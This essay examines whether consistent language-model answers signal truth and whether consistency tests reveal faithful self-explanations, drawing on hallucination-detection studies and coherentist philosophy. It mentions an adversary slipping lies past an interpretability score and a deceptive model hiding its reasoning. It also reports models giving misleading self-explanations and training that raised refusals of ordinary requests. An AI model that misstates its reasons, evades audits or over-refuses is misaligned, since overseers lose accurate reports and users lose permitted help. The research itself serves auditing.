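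Auditors care most about claims of what a model is planning or suspects, and these claims have no source text to check against. Anthropic advises reading NLA explanations for their themes and confirming important findings by other means, as its researchers did with the edited rhyme and the faulty training data. Dingeto proposes giving the target model extra training so that chosen facts stay in a form that a simple, separately fitted detector can read directly from the activation. The detector then checks the explanation. On a small pretrained model, a true claim outscored a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, it avoided about 87% of the penalty for the lies, but the detector still ranked true claims above lies 95% of the time. The method covers only facts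 chosen in advance.

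## Does giving the same answer repeatedly make the answer more likely to be true?

Suppose somebody asks the forecaster forty times how likely it is to rain, and she writes "unlikely" every time. Her consistency doesn't show that she is right. Repeating a question is the simplest consistency check, since it doesn't require converting the answer back to its original form, and people use it with language models in two ways.

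One is to choose an answer by taking the commonest, as Wang and colleagues did. The other is to catch invented facts. A model that has read a poet's date of birth many times will probably repeat it, whereas a model that is making the date up may answer 1928, then 1931, then 1940. Manakul, Liusie and Gales used this idea in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which compares an answer with further samples and flags the claims that the other samples don't support. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group sampled answers by meaning and measure how widely they scatter, using the entropy

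$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with meaning $i$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of 3.3 bits. Neither method consults an outside source, so both rely on agreement being a sign of truth.

### Two matching answers

How good a sign it is depends on whether the answers are independent. Take a question with five possible answers, and a model that picks the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Two independent answers are both right with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. They match on a wrong answer with probability $4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$. So

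$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.04} = 90\% .$$

If the second answer copies the first, the two are certain to match, so the match provides no evidence and the chance of being right stays at 60%.

Even when two answers are independent, their agreement is weaker evidence if wrong answers tend to be the same. If each answer is right 60% of the time and every wrong answer is the same popular misconception, two answers will match on that misconception 16% of the time, and a matching answer will be right only $0.36/0.52 = 69\%$ of the time.

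Samples from one model fall between copying and independence. The random draws are separate, but the same network makes all of them, with the same training behind it. As a simple picture, suppose the training has settled the model's answer to a share $c$ of questions. On those it always answers the same way, and is right 60% of the time. On the rest it draws afresh each time, as above. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.6c + 0.36(1-c)}{c + 0.40(1-c)} .$$

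This gives 90% for $c = 0$, 69% for $c = 0.5$, and 60% for $c = 1$. When half the questions are settled, a match therefore loses most of its benefit.

Here, asking more times makes a consistent answer less likely to be right. With $c = 0.5$, an answer given ten times in a row is right 60% of the time, compared with 69% for an answer given twice in a row. Ten matching answers almost never occur on an unsettled question, so the tester mainly learns from them that the question is settled.

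Real models are presumably right more often when they answer consistently, since widely repeated claims are mostly true, so ten identical answers may be very good evidence. But repetition alone doesn't show how often consistent answers are right. Choosing the most common answer has the same limit. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

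### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have long debated the more general question of whether claims are more likely to be true when they cohere, or fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Witnesses could tell a vast number of false stories, so two false stories would rarely match by chance. This is the calculation above with thousands of possible answers instead of five.

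Laurence BonJour later claimed that the argument works even if no witness has any credibility alone. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that, under the usual definition of independence, agreement can strengthen the evidence only if the witnesses have some credibility alone. For example, if a model guesses evenly among five answers, each answer has a 20% chance of being right. Two independent guesses match 20% of the time and are both right 4% of the time, so matching answers are also right $0.04/0.20 = 20\%$ of the time.

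Peter Klein and Ted Warfield (1994) raised a different objection, using a story about a detective who suspects a Mr Dunnit of murder. Dunnit had a motive and several people say they saw him do it, but a credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then the detective finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the detective's beliefs fit together much better, but it also makes them less likely to all be true, because a longer list has more chances to include a mistake. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence is not "truth conducive".

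Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that we should judge single beliefs rather than whole lists. We want to know whether Dunnit did it, and the discovery of the twin makes that more probable. Charles Cross argued in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) that BonJour's theory survives Klein and Warfield's argument because truth conduciveness depends on how probable the beliefs are given that somebody holds them, which Klein and Warfield had left out.

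Merricks's reply seems right for the detective, who found evidence of a twin. It helps less with a language model, which can produce a false explanation for a contradiction as easily as a true one. Either explanation would make the model's answers equally consistent, so an auditor should check the explanation separately.

Coherent beliefs can also be less likely to all be true than unrelated ones, if the coherent beliefs are more specific. *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive* (Olsson, 2001) gives an example from Tomoji Shogenji. Someone who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others and that someone, somewhere, is humming has unrelated beliefs that are very probably all true. The claims of medical science fit together closely, but some of them are bound to be wrong.

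Two later results show that the trouble is general. Suppose some witnesses saw a crime and name the culprit, while the others name a suspect at random. Two witnesses, each as likely as the other to have seen it, name the same person. Their chance of being right depends on how many suspects there are and how many witnesses saw the crime:

| Share of witnesses who saw the crime | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
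|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

Two witnesses naming the same suspect is more striking when there are ten suspects than when there are two. Shogenji's measure of coherence, which divides the probability of one claim given the other by its probability alone, is 10 for ten suspects and 2 for two. If half the witnesses saw the crime, matching reports are more likely to be right with ten suspects than with two, but if only a tenth saw it, they are less likely to be right with ten. A measure of coherence depends only on the content of the reports and its prior probability, so it ranks the two pairs of reports the same way in both cases and must give the wrong order in one of them.

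Olsson proved a general version in *Against Coherence* (2005). Any measure that distinguishes between cases of full agreement like these will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had proved a similar result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) for sets of three claims. Both proofs grant conditions that favour coherence:

- The witnesses don't influence one another.
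- Each report is at least slightly credible alone.
- The witnesses are equally reliable in the two cases under comparison.

Agreement can still be evidence of truth. In all four cells of the table, a second witness who agrees makes the answer more likely to be true, since one witness alone would be right 55%, 19%, 75% and 55% of the time (reading along the rows). The proofs rule out only a general rule that more coherence means a higher probability of truth.

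Hartmann later defended coherence. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes judging measures of coherence by how well they track truth, and argues that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is missing. Other philosophers have found weaker links between coherence and truth that the proofs don't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure, the more coherent set of claims was usually also more probable. It also credits William Roche, who wrote *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, with showing that learning a set is coherent raises the probability of each claim in it, though perhaps only a little.

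These seem good reasons to rely on coherence in everyday life, where reports often come from different people. But Hartmann and Trpin also assume independent, partly reliable sources. Forty samples from one network fit the independence assumption less well, because they are more like forty interviews with one witness than reports from forty people.

### What hallucination detectors pick up

Researchers have to measure whether a model's consistent answers are usually right. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. They count a model's answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

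One question described a woman 28 weeks pregnant whose doctors were testing her for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. Llama3-8B-Instruct, the same model with further training, chose tetracycline every time. That answer was wrong, and tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who repeated the question this way would have noticed that Llama3-8B was guessing, but might have been reassured by Llama3-8B-Instruct's consistency.

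Overall accuracy did not distinguish guessing from consistent error. On Med-HALT, the set of medical questions this one came from, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, and their scores varied little between versions of the prompt. Yet Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%. Both figures would rise if the researchers tried more versions, because a single change is enough to count. The kind of error also depended on the subject. Most errors on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, were consistent, while many more of the errors on Med-HALT were inconsistent.

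Ganesh and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting hallucinations, including entropy and an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over right answers and over wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. At the 5% significance level, the detectors distinguished consistent from inconsistent answers in eleven of the twelve combinations of detector and benchmark, but right from wrong answers in only six.

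The paper concludes that detectors pick up consistency and "not correctness", which is a little too strong given those six. On one benchmark of encyclopedia facts, the SelfCheckGPT adaptation separated right answers from wrong ones better than it separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones. Significance tests also don't measure how large a difference is. But on TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors reliably separated right from wrong. This fits the calculation with two matching answers, since a detector that measures how much samples differ can't find an error they all share.

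The models were fairly small and date from 2021 to 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the reason for the failure doesn't depend on size, and the remedy is outside information. When Ganesh and colleagues let models look up Wikipedia passages, more answers became consistently right. Rewording a question could also change which passage the search returned, so many consistent errors became inconsistent, which arguably makes them easier to catch.

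### Agents that take the same route

Larger models do better. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B as agents that could search for articles and open them before answering. Each model attempted each of 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs, and most questions required facts from more than one article. Mehta measures consistency by the models' actions rather than their answers. A question is consistent for a model if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

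The models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions they answered consistently and 41% to 65% of those they answered inconsistently. Part of this gap exists because easy questions produce both short routes and right answers. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. The control may be too strict, since Mehta measured difficulty by how often these same four models were right.

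On the 36 hardest questions, the models followed a consistent route in 61 cases and were wrong in 52 of them, or 85%. Most answers to these questions were going to be wrong, because a question counted as hard only if the four models averaged under 40% on it. About 30% of the 52 recorded errors were also correct answers that the scoring program rejected, such as "Pasek and Paul" where it expected "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors in 61 cases. With more lenient scoring, the models were still 9 to 16 points more accurate on consistent hard questions than on inconsistent ones, but a consistent answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

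Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, compared with the 5 to 17 points that Mehta cites from Wang and colleagues' work on single answers. Mehta attributes the small gain to early mistakes that commit an agent to a wrong answer and often recur across runs.

Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. It raised the accuracy of Claude, GPT-5 and Llama from between 74% and 82% to about 88%, but left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about a point. Agreement also predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. Mehta measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models in this comparison, and stated confidence scored 0.48 to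 0.55.

A model that answers more consistently also repeats its mistakes more consistently. Claude's answers were consistent on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. If newer models are even more consistent, disagreement between answers will reveal a smaller share of their errors.

### Changing the context

A thermometer in direct sunlight gives the same wrong reading no matter how often someone checks it. Moving it into the shade reveals the error. If the factory misprinted the scale, moving the thermometer won't reveal the error, but comparing it with another thermometer will.

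Asking a model the same question again is like looking at the thermometer again. It varies the random draw of words but keeps the wording, the order of the options and whatever associations they trigger. Changing something irrelevant can dislodge an answer that depended on it. Suppose a model's answers are completely settled and right 60% of the time, so that repetition reveals nothing. Now suppose that a change of context dislodges half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Among the answers that survive,

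$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unchanged}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.54}{0.74} = 73\% .$$

The improvement occurs only if wrong answers change more often than right ones. If half of each changed, 60% of the unchanged answers would still be correct.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this by putting a neutral sentence in front of each question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they might remark that artists can release an EP at any stage of a career. They collected 30 answers with no added sentence and 30 with added sentences, and scored each question by

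$$C3 = 1 - \tilde D\big(P(Y \mid x),\; P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\tilde D$ is a distance between the two spreads of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A model whose answers don't shift scores 1. These are the AUROC figures for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models:

| Benchmark | Same question repeated | Question paraphrased | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
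| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

The added sentence beat repetition on all six benchmarks, by 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing did worse than repetition on all six, even though it also changes the wording. Wu and colleagues think this is because a paraphrase, unlike an added sentence, can alter what the question means. A correct answer may then change because the question did, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of error.

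Under this formula, a model that guessed evenly among the same few options with and without the sentence would score close to 1 despite knowing nothing, because its two spreads of answers would be identical. When a question has thousands of possible answers, two sets of 30 guesses will hardly overlap, which may be why the method still works on short facts. The problem could be more serious for multiple-choice questions, including the statistics questions, which had the lowest score in the table.

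Consistent errors passed this test too, and Wu and colleagues warn that a model "can be consistent and still wrong". They found a cluster of statistics questions that the models usually got wrong while hardly changing their answers, probably because of shared misconceptions.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the conversation favoured Palis.

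Unlike a neutral remark, agreement among several people on Palis is some evidence for Palis, and a person with a hazy memory of the union's officers might reasonably go along with them. So the 33.8% reflects how readily the model defers as well as how well it knows the fact. In one set of the paper's later tests, the model was noticeably more accurate when a single speaker gave the true answer than when the whole group agreed on a wrong one.

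Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which facts would hold up. For each one, they wrote about eight related questions, for instance about other parts of Viana's career, and defined the score

$$S = \hat p(\text{target}) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p(\text{neighbour}_i)^{1/m},$$

where each $\hat p$ is the share of samples in which the model was right. If a model always gets the target and seven of eight neighbours right, and the eighth neighbour 10% of the time, it scores $0.1^{1/8} \approx 0.75$. They then took facts that four models already answered perfectly and compared those with the highest and lowest scores. When other speakers gave misleading answers or information, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% for the top 35% of facts and by 23% to 29% for the bottom 35%.

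This is decent evidence that a model's answer about a fact is more stable when the model also knows related facts. The score can't be used to detect truth, because calculating it requires the correct answers and the comparison included only facts the models already had right. A model with a coherent set of misconceptions might give wrong answers just as consistently. The paper treats the score as a measure of "belief", but steady answers may not reveal what a model believes, which matters for telling a lie from a mistake.

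### What a contradiction establishes

A model can also give inconsistent answers when it is nearly always right on the original questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four rewordings of each. Some rewordings kept the correct answer and others reversed it. A typical question states that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that if the ground isn't wet then it isn't raining. Another asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet.

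GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. In 38.6% of the families, it answered the original correctly and at least one rewording incorrectly. Having five chances to make a mistake explains only a small part of this. If the model had a 98.9% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would still get all five right in about 95% of the families.

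Most of the errors came from logic rather than wording. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the contrapositive right 72.4% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the original and a passive-voice version. The contrapositive is logically equivalent to the original but takes an extra step to apply, so these failures look more like limited skill than the lack of a settled view. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, answered every question correctly in 96.9% of the families. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to reason harder raised its score to 85.4%.

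Reasoning didn't help everywhere. On questions about "all" and "some", the larger GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 20% with more reasoning, because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250 and was wrong every time. It also gave this answer to nearly half of the original questions in that category, so some families contained the same mistake several times. Gu and Chen's "family consistency" measure requires correct answers, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every equivalent version would also fail it.

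If two answers to one question contradict each other, at least one of them is false. This holds whether or not the answers are independent and however reliable the model is. When a question has only one right answer, disagreement also limits how often the model can be right about it:

$$0 \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \max_a \, p_a ,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. A model that spreads its samples evenly over five different answers is right at most 20% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer could be right every time or never, because agreement raises the upper limit to 100% and leaves the lower one at zero.

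If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, its original answer was almost always right, so a user who discarded both would usually have lost a correct answer. The user would also need to know that the two questions were equivalent, which is harder to guarantee with automatic paraphrases than with Gu and Chen's hand-checked families of questions.

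Mehta's agents show a similar asymmetry in practice, although they differed in their routes and not necessarily in their answers. From the published counts, we can work out how strongly a consistent set of runs favours a right majority answer, and how strongly an inconsistent set favours a wrong one:

| Model | Consistent runs favour "right" by | Inconsistent runs favour "wrong" by |
|---|---|---|
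| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

For three of the four models, inconsistency was clearly stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than consistency was that it was right. This is partly because those models were consistent on most questions, including many they got wrong. For Claude, a consistent set of runs would raise a 60% chance of being right to only about 67%, while an inconsistent set would lower it to about 36%. Llama, the fourth model, reached even right answers by varied routes, so its inconsistency was hardly evidence of error.

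## Do consistency tests of a model's explanations reveal its actual reasons?

A model can give the same answer every time and still give a false account of its reasons. A tester can check the account with a round trip from behaviour to explanation and back. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. The tester then uses the explanation to predict how the model will answer a slightly different question, and asks that question to see whether the prediction is right.

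Suppose a film review reads, "The acting was great, the ending was amazing, and I'd happily watch it again." A model calls it positive and names "great" and "amazing" as the decisive words. The tester blacks out both words and shows the model the altered review in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer. If those two words decided its answer, the model should no longer be able to tell whether the review is positive. If it still answers "positive", perhaps because of "happily", the explanation fails the test.

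Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran this test on five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. In one variant, the model itself blacked out the decisive words. In another, it edited the text to change its own verdict. For example, after rejecting a CV for a software job, a model changed the applicant's biology degree to one in computer science. It passed if it accepted the edited CV in a fresh conversation.

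The results followed no general pattern. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best at editing, Mistral at listing words, and the larger Falcon at blacking them out. The largest Llama 2 model produced reliable word lists on only two of the four tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general.

Some failures were probably unavoidable, because a review often contains enough evidence to support the same verdict even after some of it is removed. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blacked out each word of a short message in turn to find the one that most affected a model's verdict. Removing that word changed the verdict only 34% of the time for one model and 30% for another. A model that could name only one word would therefore fail about two-thirds of the tests,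 even if it always named the word that mattered most.

A model can pass this test more easily by listing more words, and one that names half the review will pass without explaining much. A tester should also black out the same number of other words for comparison, because a model that answers "unknown" whenever it sees a blacked-out word would pass no matter which words it had named.

### Sequences with two right answers

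Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, used number sequences that have more than one correct continuation. After 7, 11, 15, the next number could be 19, if the rule is to add four, or 15 again, if the rule is to multiply successive whole numbers by three and set the last two binary digits of each result to 1. Under the second rule, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are multiplied to give 6, 9, 12 and 15, which then become 7, 11, 15 and 15. The researchers gave OpenAI models a list of possible rules. They asked for the next number in one conversation and the rule in another, then checked whether the rule produced the number.

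It did so 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Choosing at random among valid answers would have given 8.5% to 15%.

Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because a model that always favours the simplest rule would give 19 in one conversation and "add four" in the other, even if it had reached 19 some other way. The models also had alternatives available. Text-davinci-003, the only one whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly always ranked the other correct continuations above every wrong one. When the researchers told the models to choose randomly between valid answers, consistency hardly changed, which suggests a stable preference.

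### What newer models can do

Newer models can easily edit an input so that their own answer changes, partly because they make such large edits. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) described houses by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked models whether each would cost more than $1.5 million. They tested each model on every possible combination of these features, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a house so that the model's answer would flip.

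OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on houses and on two similar tasks about income and heart disease. But in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it returned the biggest house the rules allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. Anyone could have guessed that this house would count as expensive, so the edit reveals almost nothing about how o3 judges houses.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, o3's success rate fell to around 40%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. Random variation explains little of this, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91% of its failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning suggests a different cause. In the 30 samples the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own verdict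 and often treated the task as being about some other model. Telling it to predict its own verdict raised its success rate on the house task only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated Madsen's editing test on ten open models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, and the edits mostly stayed close to the original text. The researchers interpret this as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But the larger models may simply understand film reviews better. Changing "great" to "terrible" would change almost any reader's verdict, and Madsen and colleagues had already noted that a model could pass by imitating people well both when editing the review and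 when classifying the edited version.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify their reasons before editing. The edits then fell more often on passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the verdict less often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the general risk that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided.

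### The objection that a pass proves too little

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other without examining the process that produced them. Very different processes can produce consistent outputs. A model that has learned to imitate both human answers and human explanations might use one part of its network for the answer and an unrelated part for the explanation. A deceptive model might give explanations that match its answers while hiding how it reached them. So a pass shows only that the model's outputs are consistent, which Parcalabescu and Frank call necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

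They also ran the existing tests side by side on 11 open models, and the results differed widely. On one set of problems, a Llama 2 model passed 1% of the time on one test and 65% on another. Some disagreement is natural, because certain tests examine reasoning written before the answer and others examine explanations written afterwards. But GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 0% on three tests and 100% on two others because it barely reacts to changes in its input. That counts as a failure when a test requires the answer to change and as a pass when a test requires it to stay the same, so the 100% scores are hard to describe as faithfulness.

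The objection seems right about the number sequences, because that test compares two statements without interfering with whatever produced the number. Blacking out words, however, is an experiment on the model. If removing "great" changes the verdict and removing other words doesn't, then "great" influenced the verdict. This reveals something about the process, but not how the word had its influence. The model might have counted cheerful adjectives or judged the reviewer's mood, and the verdict would change in either case.

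Separate parts of the network matter more for self-knowledge than for faithfulness, since even a correct guess, like the translator's about the parrot, is a faithful explanation. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. For example, "great" may have settled the verdict even if "happily" would have settled it had "great" been absent.

### A measure that looks at the input

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which words of the input the model relied on when answering with which words it relied on when explaining. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the players are the input words. The Shapley value $\phi_j$ of word $j$ is the average change in the probability of the model's output when that word joins a selection of the others. Dividing by the total gives each word's share,

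$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

Let $a_j$ be the share of word $j$ in producing the answer, and $e_j$ its share in producing the explanation, averaged over the words of the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}} .$$

Suppose the words "great", "ending" and "film" have 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the influence on a model's answer. If their shares of the influence on the explanation are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.99. If the explanation relies mainly on "film", with shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.26. Real models scored much lower than 0.99, with averages from −0.21 to 0.35 on three of the tasks. On those tasks, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training.

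The objection also applies to CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge is a measure of self-consistency. They present it as a step closer to the model's inner workings, but it gets only slightly closer, because it computes Shapley values by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the output probabilities change.

A more serious weakness is that CC-SHAP does not account for the explanation's meaning. If a model relied on the word "great" for its answer and then claimed "The word 'great' had no effect on me", the false explanation could still score well, because the model would probably rely heavily on "great" to write it. A true explanation such as "I gave no weight to the film's length" could score badly, because the model has to use a word it had ignored when answering.

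In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. They then copied activations from one question into another, at one position in the network at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the answer and the explanation evidently depend on much of the same internal activity.

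Some correlation is expected because the model reads the same question in both cases. A version trained without a penalty for changing its behaviour had a correlation of 0.53, and its explanations described the original model better than they described the trained version. So for explanations that amount to little more than "my answer would change to B", the correlation of 0.89 is decent evidence against two unrelated pathways in this model. It doesn't show that a longer explanation would be complete or true.

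### What a failed test refutes

People can learn a good deal about what a model will do from a failed consistency test, without examining its internals. If a model says it would have rejected an applicant who lacked a computer science degree, then accepts the same applicant without one, its claim was wrong. Nothing discovered about the model's internals could make the explanation a good guide to that case.

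*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly, whatever produced the first.

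The same paper measures how useful explanations are for prediction in general. Other models try to predict a model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it, and the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} .$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 0.3. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The explanations helped overall, but in 5% to 15% of cases they were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these cases may be due to an unstable answer rather than a bad explanation.

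Madsen and colleagues, however, consider a failed test less informative than a passed one, because another prompt or sample might have produced a faithful explanation. That is a good reason not to conclude that the model can't explain itself, but the failure still counts against the explanation the user read.

A failed test also refutes only what the explanation implies. If a model still calls a text positive after the word "great" is removed, its claim "I would not have called it positive without 'great'" is false. The weaker claim "'Great' made me more confident" could still be true, and a vaguer explanation may imply nothing that a tester can check.

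### Changing the description or changing the behaviour

Pres and colleagues propose in their position paper that developers train models for consistency as well as test for it. They distinguish two ways this training can succeed, by changing the model's description to fit its behaviour or by changing its behaviour to fit the description.

Doi and colleagues changed the description by training models to name the word whose removal had most affected the verdict. For the smaller of their two models, the share of one-word explanations that passed rose from 12% to 30%, close to the maximum possible 34%. The trained models also became better at editing a text to change their own verdict, so they had learned more than a format.

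Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried both directions. Their method samples a description and a behaviour in separate conversations and rewards the model when the two agree. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines which of them the training changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} .$$

One of their tasks resembles Bartsch's sequences, with the advantage that the researchers knew what the model's answers were based on. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with a different bias, and told it the biases of only half of them. It learned to produce the right mix of heads and tails for the other coins but couldn't state their biases. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own flips on 40 of those coins. On the remaining ten, the match between stated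 and actual bias rose from an $R^2$ (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins did about as well.

The other task concerned requests that a model might refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's stated rule was not to respond to requests involving discrimination, but it complied when asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training could remove this inconsistency by making the stated rule more permissive or by making the model refuse.

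When training changed only the descriptions, they became much more accurate. An outside model read each rule and wrote requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. When training changed only the behaviour, this figure rose from 36% to 62%, and the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1% to 10%, an increase that users would surely notice, although the paper calls it a small shift.

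A model can become more consistent by correcting its description of its behaviour or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. Correcting the description makes it better at reporting what it does. If it instead starts refusing requests because the rule it stated requires it to, its inaccurate report becomes true, but it needn't have learned anything about itself. A tester who sees only the final agreement can't tell which of these happened, and would have to compare the trained model's descriptions and behaviour with those from before training.

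The stated rules may have contributed little even to the improvement in behaviour. A comparison model, trained on general judgements of its responses without seeing any rule, did slightly better than 62%. On a separate set of borderline requests, reading the behaviour-trained model's rules made an outside model's predictions worse, with an NSG of −0.29. During training, Llama judged whether its own responses followed its rules, so it may have become consistent with its own reading of a vague rule, which an outsider would read differently.

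Models also became more consistent without changing much, by giving vague descriptions of their behaviour. In early attempts, these descriptions often collapsed into "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour by a model that considers itself safe. To prevent this, Pres, Ruis and colleagues asked for specific conditions and had judges with conflicting ethical outlooks score each description, since a vague one leaves the judges more room to disagree. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B refused so few that a vague description scored as well as a precise one.

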